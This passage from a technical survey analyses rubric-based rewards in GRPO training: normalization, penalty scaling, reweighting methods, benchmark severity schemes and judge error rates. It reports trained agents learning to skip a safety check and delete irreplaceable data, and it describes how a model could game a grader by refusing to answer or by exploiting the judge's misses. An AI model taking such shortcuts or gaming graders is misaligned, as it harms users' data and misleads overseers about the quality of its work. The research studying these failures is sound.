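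Near-ties cause the opposite problem. If seven responses score 0.40 and the eighth scores 0.39, the eighth gets a normalized advantage of −2.65, as if it were far worse than the others. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the minimum noise in a normalized update grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks, so a judge's small mistakes can have the most effect in groups where the responses hardly differ. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* points out a related risk. Rescaling each requirement's scores within the group could raise scores to full credit even when every response fails an essential requirement. The paper's own rescaling method keeps those scores below the pass mark.

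### Raising the penalty for rare harm

Dong, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *TAP*, tested larger penalties in actual training. They trained tool-using agents and calculated rewards with fixed rules, without a rubric or judge. Their benchmark, SafeTask, has 1,295 harmless-sounding office jobs with a hidden hazard. In one, the agent has to delete three outdated pricing tables. Usually nothing depends on them, but in 10% of attempts they hold 1,126 prices that exist nowhere else. Deleting everything at once takes two tool calls, while the careful route typically takes seven, and each call slightly reduces the reward.

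The hazard is present in 12.4% of attempts on average. Dong and colleagues kept only jobs where acting directly earns 0.03 to 0.30 more on average than the best safe route. Given this setup, ordinary GRPO unsurprisingly taught the agents to skip the check. In a more informative test, the researchers multiplied every negative reward by 4 or 8. The table shows the percentage of hazardous attempts that ended in harm.

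| | Qwen3-8B | OLMo-3-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 91.6 | 84.8 | 78.9 |
| GRPO | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.0 |
| GRPO, penalties × 4 | 98.6 | 98.0 | 99.3 |
| GRPO, penalties × 8 | 94.3 | 94.8 | 95.9 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 81.6 | 56.9 |

Even with penalties eight times as large, all three agents ended up more harmful than before training. With unnormalized rewards, that increase should have been enough to remove the incentive to take the shortcut on a typical job. At the median hazard rate of 8% and the median original penalty of 0.70, it adds about 0.39 to the average penalty for acting directly, which is more than the shortcut's largest advantage.

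Their explanation starts from the limit derived above, that increasing a penalty beyond a certain size hardly affects the advantages. This can't be the whole explanation, because in a group with a catastrophe, a very large penalty leaves the agents that checked with above-average rewards. The damage comes from groups where nothing goes wrong and the penalty therefore never applies.

Suppose two attempts in a group of 32, the size used in the study, check first and the other thirty act directly. If none of the thirty ends in catastrophe, the small cost of checking is the only difference in the group, and dividing by the group's standard deviation magnifies it, so each careful attempt gets −3.87. If three of the thirty end in catastrophe, even an unlimited penalty gives each careful attempt only +0.32. One group without a catastrophe therefore cancels about twelve groups with three. At a hazard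 rate of 8%, about one group in twelve has no catastrophe, so the two effects roughly balance however large the penalty is.

TAP leaves the penalty alone and changes how the rewards become advantages. It takes the usual normalized reward $z_i$ and gives the worst responses exponentially more weight:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{-2 z_i}}{\sum_j e^{-2 z_j}}, \qquad A_i = 1 - G\,w_i$$

In the group of eight with one penalized response, that response now gets an advantage of −6.87 instead of −2.65. The size of the penalty still cancels out, but the failure counts for more. The weighting can also change the sign of a middling response's advantage. In the first row of the earlier table, the responses scoring 0.8 go from −0.54 to +0.62 because they avoided the worst result. In SafeTask, the middling response comes from the agent that gave up some reward to run a check.

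TAP reduced harm in all three models, which still completed at least 94% of the jobs when no hazard was present. Applying the exponential weights to unnormalized rewards worked less well, with harm rates of 71.9%, 90.8% and 99.6%. The rewards in a group become more alike during training, so without normalization the extra weight on the worst attempt shrinks. But most of these figures come from a single training run, and the prompts for Qwen and Gemma explicitly asked for as few tool calls as possible, which encourages the shortcut.

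The algebra carries over to rubrics because GRPO treats all rewards the same way, whatever their source. The hidden hazard mostly does not carry over, because reckless deletion is usually harmless, whereas an answer that omits advice to see a doctor always has that flaw, and a judge can penalize it every time. The nearest equivalent in a rubric is a failure that few responses commit or that the judge only sometimes notices. TAP's weighting would also make false alarms more harmful, because a response the judge wrongly failed could get −6.87.

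### Moving weight to requirements that can teach

Responses can also tie on a single requirement. If all the responses in a group meet it, or all violate it, it adds the same amount to every reward, and that amount cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward.

Tyagi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally*, measured how often a model's responses to a prompt all meet a requirement or all fail it. Before any rubric training, two models answered each of 1,300 prompts repeatedly. Some prompts were about images, and others came from HealthBench, a collection of health conversations with requirements written by physicians. 17–26% of the requirements were met by every response, and another 20–33% were met by none. These requirements carried 45–51% of the total weight but could not teach the model anything at that point. They included about half of the most heavily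 weighted requirements.

Their method, POW3R, gives each requirement a factor $\alpha_j$, which starts at 1 and changes after every pass through the data:

1. Find the share $p_j$ of responses that met the requirement, and from it the spread $g_j = \sqrt{p_j(1-p_j) + 0.0001}$. The spread is largest when half of the responses met it.
2. Divide $g_j$ by the weighted average spread in the requirement's category, such as truthfulness or style. Call the result $\rho_j$.
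3. Move $\rho_j$ halfway towards 1 and keep it within limits: $\hat{\alpha}_j = \text{clip}(0.5 + 0.5\rho_j,\ 0.67,\ 1.5)$.
4. Change the factor slowly, so that the new $\alpha_j$ is 0.8 times the old one plus 0.2 times $\hat{\alpha}_j$.
5. Multiply the human weight by $\alpha_j$, then rescale so that every category still counts equally.

Tyagi and colleagues compared POW3R with three fixed rewards: an all-or-nothing reward, the ordinary weighted sum, and a version that counts every category equally but never changes the weights. The table shows the results, in percent, for one 4-billion-parameter model on each dataset.

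| | Image tasks: score | Image tasks: all required items met | HealthBench: score | HealthBench: perfect answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 42.6 | 14.7 | 28.0 | 4.2 |
| All-or-nothing | 42.8 | 14.6 | 27.8 | 4.0 |
| Weighted sum | 47.1 | 17.9 | 29.6 | 3.8 |
| Equal categories | 47.9 | 18.7 | 30.5 | 4.6 |
| POW3R | 48.8 | 20.2 | 32.7 | 5.4 |

With three models on each dataset, POW3R came first in 24 of 30 comparisons. Its rubric scores were 0.8 to 2.2 points higher than those of equal categories. The all-or-nothing reward changed no model's score by more than 0.2 points, probably because so many groups contained no perfect response and therefore provided no training signal.

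POW3R leads, but the reason is less clear. Tyagi and colleagues emphasize that it widens the spread of rewards within a group by 25–37% before normalization, but GRPO then divides by that spread. If half of the weight is on requirements that don't vary, removing it doubles both the differences between responses and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same. Any benefit must come from changing the balance among requirements that do vary, or from separating responses whose different verdicts added up to the same score.

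POW3R also reportedly needed 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps to reach a given score. On the image tasks it reached 46% at step 83, the first checkpoint, while equal categories took until step 332. The method as described does not easily explain this early lead. The published settings allow at most 32 prompts per step, so by step 83 the model had trained on at most a third of the 8,000 prompts. If the factors change only after a full pass, they were all still 1, and the two methods were using identical rewards. Either the factors change sooner than the description suggests or the lead has some other cause.

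Adaptive weights can undervalue an essential requirement that every response fails. Suppose this requirement has a weight of 5, and half of the responses meet the only other requirement in its category, which has a weight of 3. Over repeated passes, the factors multiplying these weights approach 0.67 and 1.5, so the weights approach 3.35 and 4.5. This is harmless while every response fails the essential requirement, because that requirement doesn't affect their relative scores. But if one response then meets only the essential requirement, it scores below a response that meets only the lesser one, although the human weights put it well ahead. The essential requirement's factor recovers once the verdicts vary, but it closes only a fifth of the remaining gap on each pass.

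*Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) avoids this by leaving the weight of an inactive requirement unused instead of redistributing it to the others. The essential requirement counts at its full weight again when responses begin to differ on it.

### A bonus that cancels

Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, also set out to give GRPO more differences to learn from. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions about the heart, in groups of six responses. Their best reward was

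$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{\,1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of requirements in the rubric. The score $\hat{s}$ is the share of positive points earned minus half the share of negative points incurred, with a minimum of zero. On 500 heart-related HealthBench prompts, accuracy rose from 0.362 to 0.502. A second reward, which added a bonus for a perfect response, reached 0.498. The two aggregation methods from *Rubrics as Rewards* did much worse, at 0.396 for the explicit formula and 0.412 for the judge's single overall score.

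Ahmadi and colleagues partly credit the term in brackets, which gives higher rewards for longer rubrics and was meant to produce larger updates on difficult prompts. It can't do that under GRPO, because all six responses to a prompt share one rubric and therefore the same $n$, so the bracket and the 20 both cancel. Only the exponent and the treatment of negative points can change the advantages. The explicit formula they used for comparison also gives partial credit, but it assigns fixed weights to broad labels such as "essential" and "optional", so the choice of weights may explain part of the gap. Multiplying all the rewards for a dangerous prompt doesn't make it count for more either, because that multiplier also cancels.

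A clinician among the authors reviewed 56 of the best model's responses and found 61% acceptable. She rated only one as unsafe, but judged that eight could cause serious or life-threatening harm if someone acted on them without further advice. Five missed an emergency referral. The other models had no such review, so these results can't show whether the new reward made these failures rarer.

### Normalizing rewards separately

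In the lava example, normalizing each reward before combining them made the weights work as intended. Liu and colleagues developed this into a general method called GDPO. Their first example has two responses and two pass/fail rewards. If one response earns nothing, GRPO gives the other the same advantage whether it earns one reward or both. GDPO normalizes each reward within the group, multiplies the results by their weights and adds them, so earning both rewards counts twice as much as earning one. In the tool-calling test, GDPO formatted 81% of answers correctly, compared with 76% for GRPO, and its average accuracy was 32.8%, compared with 30.2%.

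Requirements still don't count in exact proportion to the designer's weights, because dividing by each requirement's own standard deviation favors those that few responses fail or few pass. Suppose four of eight responses in a group fail an essential requirement with a weight of 5, and one fails a minor requirement with a weight of 1. Under GDPO, the essential requirement counts about 3.3 times as much as the minor one, rather than 5 times. If all eight fail the essential requirement, it still provides no training signal.

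Weights also did little when one reward was much easier to earn. Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Reducing the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME, a hard mathematics competition, by at most 1.3 points. Giving the length reward only when the answer was also correct worked better. With GDPO, this raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, though overlong answers rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. The equivalent in a rubric would be to give credit for minor requirements only to responses that meet the essential one.

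Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, applied separate normalization to rubrics. They noticed that as a chat model's total rubric score rose, its conciseness scores fell, because padding an answer helped it meet more of the other requirements. They sorted the requirements into broad dimensions, normalized each dimension within the group and gave them all equal weight. Late in training, the model averaged 72.5 on Arena-Hard, a test of general conversation, against 67.4 with the ordinary rubric reward. The gain on HealthBench was smaller, from 53.8 to 55.7. However, the method discards the designer's weights between dimensions, so communication style counts as much as safety whenever a rubric covers both.

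*What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of training logs, records four failed attempts at separate normalization. None beat a baseline that kept correctness dominant and gave the secondary rewards only when the answer was correct. One attempt crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so the logs are weak evidence against the method. Their explanation for the first and last failures, that normalizing every reward separately diluted the signal for correctness, is more relevant to rubrics.

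## How published scoring schemes set weights, severities and ceilings

Someone has to decide how large a penalty should be before a training algorithm can rescale it. Benchmark designers have made this decision many times, often with translators, physicians or finance professionals, and their formulas reflect what these people consider a fair total. One team used a statistical test to choose its weights, while others picked values that seemed sensible to them.

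### Severity multipliers in translation

The best-known way of weighting errors by severity comes from translation. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), a framework from the mid-2010s, an assessor marks every error in a translation and gives it a type, such as mistranslation or punctuation, and a severity. A minor error is noticeable but harmless, a major error changes or obscures the meaning, and a critical error makes the text unfit for use. The usual multipliers are 1, 5 and 25. Error types can have weights of their own, which correspond to importance and are 1 by default. A common version of the score divides the total penalty by the length of the text:

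$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{n_{\text{minor}} + 5\,n_{\text{major}} + 25\,n_{\text{critical}}}{\text{number of words}}\right)$$

A 200-word medicine leaflet with four minor errors and one major error has a penalty of 9 and scores 95.5. If its only error is a wrong dose, which is critical, it scores 87.5. A 2,000-word leaflet with only that error scores 98.75, because the extra words dilute the penalty just as extra minor requirements do.

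Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) tested different error weights in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. They fixed the weight of a minor error at 1 and tried weights from 1 to 10 for a major one. For each setting, they resampled the translated segments 10,000 times and counted how often the translation systems ranked in the same order as on the full test set. A major weight of 5, with a weight of 0.1 for minor punctuation errors, gave the most stable rankings across their two language pairs. They gave a weight of 25 to any segment too garbled to count as a translation.

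Stability is a reasonable goal for a benchmark, but it doesn't measure harm. The test did not have readers judge whether a major error was five times as bad as a minor one, and a set of weights can produce the same wrong ranking every time. A designer who copies the 5:1 ratio into a rubric for medical answers is using a number that worked for comparing translation systems.

### Points set by physicians

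For HealthBench, Arora, Wei and colleagues (2025) had 262 physicians write requirements for 5,000 health conversations. Each requirement is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a response should not do. A response's score is the sum of the points for every requirement that fits it, divided by the total positive points, as in the usual training formula but without clipping each response's score. Suppose a physician gave 10 points for sending the feverish baby to a doctor, 6 for listing danger signs, 4 for explaining the thermometer and −9 for recommending an adult dose of a painkiller. A response that lists the danger signs and explains the thermometer but doesn't mention the doctor scores 10/20, or 0.50. If it also recommends the painkiller, it scores 1/20, or 0.05. HealthBench has no ceiling, so how much an essential failure lowers the score depends entirely on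 the points the physician gave it.

The physicians' points have no common unit, so one physician's 10 may be another's 7. Dividing by each conversation's total removes differences in how many points physicians give overall, but not in how much more they give to important criteria than to minor ones.

HealthBench allows negative scores for single conversations and clips only the average over all conversations. A response that explains the thermometer, recommends the painkiller and does nothing else therefore scores −0.25, below an empty response at 0. A reward that clips each response's HealthBench score at 0 would treat the two responses as equal.

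*HealthBench Professional* (2026) later added a penalty for length. Without one, an extra paragraph can raise the score by meeting another requirement, and it lowers the score only if it triggers a negative item. Unlike the bonus for long rubrics in the heart-question experiment, such a length penalty would still have an effect after GRPO's normalization, because the responses in a group differ in length.

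### Ceilings that rarely change a score

Liu, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *DOGBENCH*, apply a ceiling to software documentation. In each of their tasks, an AI agent receives a code change or a report of missing documentation and has to edit the project's pages, or leave them alone if no edit is needed. Every requirement that applies is worth one point. The rubric also lists prohibited content, such as an invented command, which earns nothing if the agent avoids it and costs a point if it appears. With $R$ applicable requirements, of which the edit meets $m$, and $g$ prohibited items, the score is

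$$\tilde q = 100\,\frac{\max(0,\ m - g)}{R}$$

Liu and colleagues cap the score at 60 if an edit fails any requirement of the highest priority, P0. A P0 defect would force a revision by itself, for example an unsafe instruction or a missing step that the reader needs to finish the task. They describe the cap as "an evaluation policy" and say they did not estimate it from editing time or from maintainers' decisions to accept an edit.

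In one of their worked cases, an edit to the manual of the build tool Pants met every P0 requirement but missed a lesser one about misleading coverage reports, and scored 92.3. If that requirement had been P0, the ceiling would have lowered the score to 60. In another case, an edit for the version-control tool Jujutsu failed two P0 requirements and scored 44.4. The ceiling made no difference because the score was already below 60. All seven agents in the study had a median score of 50 or less, so at least half of each agent's edits scored too low for the ceiling to affect them.

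The ceiling is also too high to keep edits with a P0 defect below edits without one. An otherwise perfect edit with a dangerous instruction can score 60, while an edit with no P0 defect that meets 55% of its requirements scores 55. About a quarter of the benchmark's 3,273 requirements are P0. An edit that met only those would typically score about 24, so the ceiling would have to be roughly that low to guarantee the right order.

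The caps in Zhang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *PsyInterviewee*, do even less. Their study tests language models that play patients, so that mental-health interviewers can practice on them. Each simulated patient has a written profile, and a judge looks for clinical claims that the profile doesn't support. The score for clinical grounding starts at 5 and falls with every turn of the conversation that contains an error:

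$$S = \max\left(1,\ 5 - \sum_t w(s_t) - 0.2\,(n-1)\right)$$

Here $n$ is the number of turns with errors, and $w(s_t)$ is 0.8, 1.8 or 3.0 depending on whether the worst error in turn $t$ is minor, material or severe. If there are no errors, the score is 5. Counting only the worst error in a turn avoids penalizing one bad answer twice. Any severe error also caps the score at 2.0, and material errors in two or more turns cap it at 2.5.

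Neither cap can ever lower a grounding score. One severe error brings the score down to 5 − 3.0 = 2.0, which equals its cap, and two material errors bring it down to 5 − 3.6 − 0.2 = 1.2, below their cap of 2.5. A second scale, for unsupported precision, uses weights of 0.8, 1.6 and 2.5 with the same caps. On that scale, the cap of 2.0 changes the score only when a severe error is the only error, lowering it from 2.5 to 2.0.

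The formula allows minor errors to add up to a larger penalty than a grave one. Four turns with minor errors score 5 − 3.2 − 0.6 = 1.2, while one turn in which the patient invents a suicide plan that the profile rules out scores 2.0. For the cap to ensure that grave errors score lower than minor ones, the formula would also need a floor for responses with only minor errors.

The lower limit of 1 also causes ties. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as judge, the simulator PSYCHE averaged 1.00 for grounding across 30 patients, so every interview was already at the bottom of the scale and further errors could not lower its score. PSYCHE also averaged 5.00 for consistency, because a patient who keeps repeating the same invented fact never contradicts himself. Zhang and colleagues give grounding 60% of the total and the other two scales 20% each, so PSYCHE scored 2.08 out of 5 overall, with nearly half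 of that coming from consistency.

### Gates and vetoes

Maloo (2026), in *KWBench*, takes the strictest line. The benchmark has 223 professional tasks in which the obvious reading of the situation is the wrong one, such as an acquisition offer whose short deadline suggests that the buyer thinks the company is underpriced. Each task has five mandatory requirements, five "good-to-have" ones and five "ideal" ones. Failing any mandatory requirement gives a score of 0. Otherwise the score is

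$$S = 0.40 + 0.35\,\bar g + 0.25\,\bar i$$

where $\bar g$ and $\bar i$ are the shares of good-to-have and ideal requirements that the answer meets. An answer that meets all five mandatory requirements, three good-to-have ones and one ideal one scores 0.66. If it misses one mandatory requirement, it scores 0. With proportional credit for the mandatory tier, it would have kept 0.58.

In KWBench, any answer that passes the gate scores at least 0.40 and any answer that fails scores zero, so a passing answer always ranks above a failing one. This ordering depends as much on the 0.40 minimum as on the zero. The scoring schemes in DoGBench and PsyInterviewee don't guarantee it.

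Maloo defends the gate with an example. A manager needs an improvement plan for a senior engineer who has already sued one employer for wrongful dismissal. If even one goal in the plan depends on colleagues' cooperation, the engineer can later argue in court that they refused to help, and "the plaintiff only needs one opening." Meeting the other requirements doesn't make the document partly safe. The argument is good for that task but less convincing for the mandatory slot that each rubric reserves for basic facts from the source files, where an otherwise sound answer could lose its whole score over one misread figure.

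At least three language models drafted the requirements, and the author selected and edited them. Practitioners checked that the scenarios were realistic, suitably difficult and correctly reasoned, but these checks did not cover the weights of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25.

The results show why someone might want a gate. The best of 16 models from early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6, passed 27.9% of tasks. On the tasks where it scored zero, it still met about 60% of the good-to-have requirements, so a plain average would have given it substantial credit for polished work on the wrong problem. The answers that pass have similar average scores across models, from 72% to 84% for the top twelve. Maloo argues that the gate therefore can't be a noisy filter, but a gate that zeroed answers at random would also produce similar averages if the models wrote about equally well, because it would leave the average quality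 of the remaining answers unchanged. Better evidence against a noisy gate is that failures cluster in tasks with a hidden adversary and are much rarer in ordinary research and financial analysis.

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *LabInstruct*, combine almost every device discussed so far. They score AI-generated videos that are supposed to demonstrate laboratory procedures, using about 13 to 19 yes/no requirements per task. The score takes five steps:

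1. Give each violation a weight of 1 if the requirement is critical, 0.5 if it is standard and 0.25 if it is supplementary. Add these up within each of four dimensions (objects, actions, resulting states and physical plausibility) to get $V_d$.
2. Turn each total into a dimension score, $S_d = 1/(1 + V_d)$.
3. Take the geometric mean of the four dimension scores.
4. Multiply by 1 if the video violates no critical requirement, by 0.5 if it violates one and by 0 if it violates more.
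5. Multiply by 0 if the video clearly breaks any requirement about safety or about keeping the scene continuous.

The second step prevents dilution because adding requirements that the video meets does not change the score. It also avoids the negative scores that fixed deductions can produce, because the score approaches zero without reaching it as violations accumulate. However, later violations matter less. The first critical violation in a dimension lowers that dimension's score by 0.50, and the second lowers it by 0.17.

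A video whose only fault is one missing critical action has $V_d = 1$ for actions and a geometric mean of 0.84, which is multiplied by 0.5 to give a final score of 0.42. Four supplementary violations among the actions give the same $V_d$ and geometric mean but avoid the factor of 0.5, so the final score is 0.84. Fu and colleagues' description of one critical violation as equal in severity to four supplementary ones therefore holds for $V_d$ but not for the final score, because the importance of a critical requirement affects both $V_d$ and the later multiplier.

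They justify the two vetoes by saying that violations should be rare, because the starting image fixes the scene and the prompts exclude unsafe actions. But in human ratings of the longer tasks, the safety veto removed between 23% and 30% of the videos from each of the five weaker models. If the judge can't tell whether a required action happened, the scheme counts that as a violation. If the judge can't tell whether something was safe, the safety veto doesn't apply, even if there is a hazard just outside the frame.

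### Fixed budgets and unlimited penalties

*Evaluating AI Agents on Constructing Financial Spreadsheets Beyond Simple Verifiability* (Poeltl, Yen and colleagues, 2026) explains the weights in MBABench-2.0, the spreadsheet benchmark with fixed category budgets. Finance experts gave its four levels of importance base weights of 12, 5, 2 and 1. The scale is deliberately steep, so that one violation at the top level outweighs five at the third level within the same category. The paper states that these constants "were set by judgment."

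The finance experts made one adjustment that other schemes lack. Nine requirements are easy to meet by leaving the input file as it is, so their base weights are multiplied by 0.35. For example, in the assumptions category, which holds 7% of the total, having a single cell that controls all the dates is worth 2.94%, while keeping the assumptions in one place is worth 1.03%, even though the experts rated the two as equally important. POW3R does something similar during training when it moves weight away from requirements that every response meets, but the experts had to guess in advance which ones those would be.

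Even after the adjustment, returning the input file unchanged would score around 50 out of 100. Claude Code running the model Fable 5.1 averaged 90.1 at its highest effort setting, although no agent in the study produced an acceptable workbook on more than 16% of tasks. Poeltl and colleagues therefore report a separate pass rate. To pass, every final answer in a workbook must be correct, and the workbook may violate at most one other top-level requirement, two at the second level, three at the third and two at the lowest.

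They chose these allowances partly because the judge wrongly reported a violation in 1.82% of cases where experts saw none. With the allowances, a perfect workbook should pass 94.6% of the time. Without them, it would have to pass all 109 model verdicts, which would happen only about 13.5% of the time if the errors were independent. Even a gate limited to the 11 model-judged top-level requirements would reject about 18% of perfect workbooks. At the same error rate, KWBench's gate would give zero to about 9% of the answers that met all five mandatory requirements. A gate therefore needs either a much more accurate judge than an averaged score does or some tolerance for the judge's mistakes.

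At the opposite extreme, Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues (2026) set no limit on penalties in *Beyond Fluency*. They tested four models on 31 questions about Saudi dialect and culture, where a literal reading is usually wrong. For example, a phrase that literally means "may God whiten your face" is a way of thanking someone. Native speakers wrote the positive requirements before seeing any answers. They then read each answer, listed the errors it introduced and deducted points for each. An answer that earned 5 of 20 points but lost 4 points for each of three errors would score −35%.

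The lowest actual score was −44.8%, for one answer by GPT-5.6. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues allow negative scores because a wrong answer that also contains fabrications misleads people, which is worse than being unhelpful. That seems right, but it means a few bad answers can change an average a lot. Scoring that one answer at −44.8% instead of zero lowered GPT-5.6's average by 1.4 points, and the model finished only 0.5 points behind the leader, Kimi K3.

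The larger problem is that there is no fixed list of penalties. A scorer who splits one misunderstanding into three errors applies three penalties, and another scorer may split it differently. HealthBench's negative items avoid this problem because physicians wrote them into the rubric in advance, but they miss any harm that nobody anticipated.

The next table shows the score that a response with one grave failure and no other faults would get under each scheme that fixes this score in advance.

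| Scheme | The one failure | Score | Basis for the numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MQM | Critical error in a 200-word text | 87.5 of 100 | Convention |
| MBABench-2.0 | Wrong final calculation | 89.6 of 100 | Judgment of finance experts, according to Poeltl and colleagues |
| DoGBench | Any P0 defect | At most 60 of 100 | Policy choice by Liu and colleagues |
| LabInstruct | One missing critical action | 42 of 100 | Levels that Fu and colleagues chose for simplicity |
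| PsyInterviewee | One severe false claim | 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 | Fixed constants from Zhang and colleagues |
| KWBench | One mandatory requirement | 0 | Argument from consequences by Maloo |

Published schemes have no standard penalty for an essential failure, and the deduction ranges from a tenth of the score to all of it. This is partly because the failures are not equally serious, and because a benchmark with a separate pass rule can use a lenient average.

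### Whether experts agree on the numbers

Specialists within one field can also disagree, and DoGBench has the most direct evidence of this. When the team calibrated the benchmark, reviewers ranked the requirements below P0 differently. Some cared a lot about style and others very little. Some wanted full coverage, and others preferred a short path that a reader could follow easily. Liu and colleagues concluded that no single set of weights could represent these preferences, so they gave every requirement one point and used the ceiling to handle the P0 defects.

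With one point per requirement, the length of the list determines how much each failure lowers the score. Maintainers wrote their own requirements for 23 tasks without seeing the ones that language models had generated. The generated rubrics covered 220 of the maintainers' 242 requirements and contradicted only 5, but the maintainers' rubrics covered just 59.8% of the generated requirements. Many of the extra requirements were routine checks that reviewers tend to leave unsaid, and the maintainers often accepted them when they saw them later. The two sets of rubrics were therefore mostly consistent about what a good edit must contain but differed in length.

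Only one maintainer reviewed each item, so the study can't separate a project's house style from one person's taste. The ceiling depends on which requirements are marked P0, and the study provides little evidence about whether several experts would pick the same ones.

Language models also differ in how they rate importance. For one DoGBench task, the model that wrote the rubric and a second model that audited it gave different priority levels to a requirement that the documentation mention web addresses as inputs. They agreed that the feature existed, but one put the requirement at the third level and the other at the fourth. The published formula gives these levels equal weight. After two rounds, the first model adopted the auditor's rating.

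Aich and colleagues' panel also disagreed with some of the experts' weights, but its members were simulated. The other projects mostly measured agreement on verdicts. In LabInstruct, for instance, pairs of human raters gave the same verdict 80.7% of the time, but that doesn't show whether they would have called the same requirements critical.

### From ranking systems to rewarding responses

Fu and colleagues found that changing their scoring rules barely affected the ranking of eight video models. The order stayed the same when they measured violations as a share of the total weight, when they made the completion rule depend on the number of critical requirements, and when they made both changes together. When they gave no credit to videos with a critical violation, only the last two models swapped places.

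The published and strict rules rank the eight models almost identically, but they could still give different training signals, because GRPO compares responses to the same prompt. Suppose one video misses a single critical action and is otherwise perfect, and another violates no critical requirement but has three standard violations in each of the four dimensions. Under the published rule, the first scores 0.42 and the second 0.40. Under the strict rule, the first scores 0 and the second still scores 0.40. In a group containing only these two videos, switching rules would reverse the sign of both advantages. Averaging over 204 tasks hides such reversals. Model rankings from two judges, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, also agreed less on individual tasks (an average correlation of 0.35) than overall (0.71).

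A strict benchmark can also be too hard to be a good source of rewards. On 107 of KWBench's 223 tasks, none of the 16 models passed the gate. A model of similar ability training on those tasks would probably score zero on every attempt in group after group, and learn nothing from them. Such tasks are still useful on a leaderboard because they leave room for better models to score higher.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean score, so the free 50 points in MBABench-2.0 would matter less than they seem to. But an agent that tried to build the model and damaged the file's formatting could score below one that did nothing, and training would then favor doing nothing.

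Most published schemes have only scored responses from models that weren't trained to raise those scores. HealthBench is the main exception, since several teams have trained models on its rubrics or similar ones. A model trained to play a patient using only PsyInterviewee's grounding score could get full marks by refusing to discuss its symptoms. The scale gives the full 5 points if the judge confirms no false claim, and declining to answer doesn't count as one. Zhang and colleagues have other scales that can catch an unhelpful patient.

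## How well model judges detect violations and rate their severity

All of these formulas treat the judge's verdicts as correct. When a verdict is wrong, its weight multiplies the error, and a ceiling can remove most of the score because of that one mistake.

### What one wrong verdict costs

Suppose a rubric has five essential requirements worth 5 points each and lesser requirements worth 15 points, for a total of 40. In 5% of the cases where a response meets an essential requirement, the judge raises a false alarm, meaning it reports a violation that isn't there. With $m$ essential requirements and a false-alarm rate of $f$, the chance that a flawless response gets at least one false alarm is

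$$1 - (1 - f)^m$$

if the errors are independent. Here that is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 23%. The next table shows the cost under each rule, assuming that the judge makes no mistakes on the lesser requirements.

| Rule | Score after one false alarm | Average loss for a flawless response |
|---|---|---|
| Weights alone | 0.875 | 0.03 |
| Ceiling of 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.14 |
| Multiplied by 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Gate | 0 | 0.23 |

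GRPO can make this worse. Suppose the flawless response is in a group with seven mediocre ones that each score 0.75. If the judge wrongly flags one violation, the flawless response still scores 0.875 with weights alone and gets an advantage of +2.65. With the ceiling, it scores 0.40 and gets −2.65, so training pushes the model away from the best response in the group.

The judge can also make the opposite error and miss a real violation. If all eight responses fail an essential requirement, each would be capped at exactly 0.40. But if the judge misses one of the failures, that response scores above the cap and gets an advantage of +2.65. The other seven get −0.38 each, although they are no worse on that requirement. The model then learns to repeat whatever led the judge to miss the failure.

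### How often judges are wrong

A false-alarm rate of 5% may be optimistic. In *RAR²*, Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026) had experts check four judges' verdicts on responses from a model in training. The rubrics came from PRBench, a set of finance and law tasks with expert-written requirements. The last column applies the formula above to each judge's false-alarm rate.

| Judge | False alarms, when experts saw a pass | Misses, when experts saw a failure | Flawless responses capped, with five essential requirements |
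|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 37% | 22% | 90% |
| Hy4 preview | 34% | 19% | 87% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 26% | 14% | 78% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 23% | 14% | 72% |

Even with the best of these judges, a ceiling would cap most flawless responses. The figures in the last column are probably too high, because a judge's errors tend to cluster in the same responses and essential requirements may be easier to judge than others. The error rates are also rough. All four judges graded the same items, yet the share that the experts passed varies from 36.0% to 38.0% depending on the judge, so the experts may not have labeled the items independently of the judges' verdicts. Still, these rates are more than ten times the 1.82% that Poeltl and colleagues measured for spreadsheets, where a judge can often check a requirement against the file.

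Some of the disagreement between model judges and people comes from the requirements rather than the judge. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), six people labeled whether 90 responses violated a given rule, with two people labeling each response. The judge agreed with them 86.7% of the time. After correcting for chance, it agreed with them about as well as they agreed with one another.

Judges also differ in whether they tend to miss violations or raise false alarms. *UDHRBench* (2026), a benchmark on human rights, compared four judges with human labels. Grok, Gemini and Fanar missed violations more often than they raised false alarms. Fanar's misses outnumbered its false alarms by at least fourteen to one, though adding worked examples to its instructions cut the ratio to about five to one. ChatGPT raised false alarms more often than it missed violations. A single accuracy figure doesn't show this difference,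 which matters a great deal when violations cap a response's score, because a miss lets a dangerous response escape the cap and a false alarm applies it to a good one.

### Unequal gaps between met and violated requirements

*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* measures how far a judge's scores distort the designer's weights. The judges it examines answer "Yes" or "No" for each requirement, and the score is the logarithm of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities. For each requirement, the gap is the average score of responses that meet it minus the average score of those that don't. A requirement's real influence is its weight times this gap.

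The paper splits the difference between two responses' rewards into three parts:

$$R_i - R_j = B_{ij} + G_{ij} + E_{ij}$$

$B$ is what the difference would be if every requirement had the average gap, so it depends only on how many more requirements response $i$ meets. $G$ is the effect of the unequal gaps. $E$ is the remaining noise, meaning how far each score lies from the judge's average for met or violated requirements.

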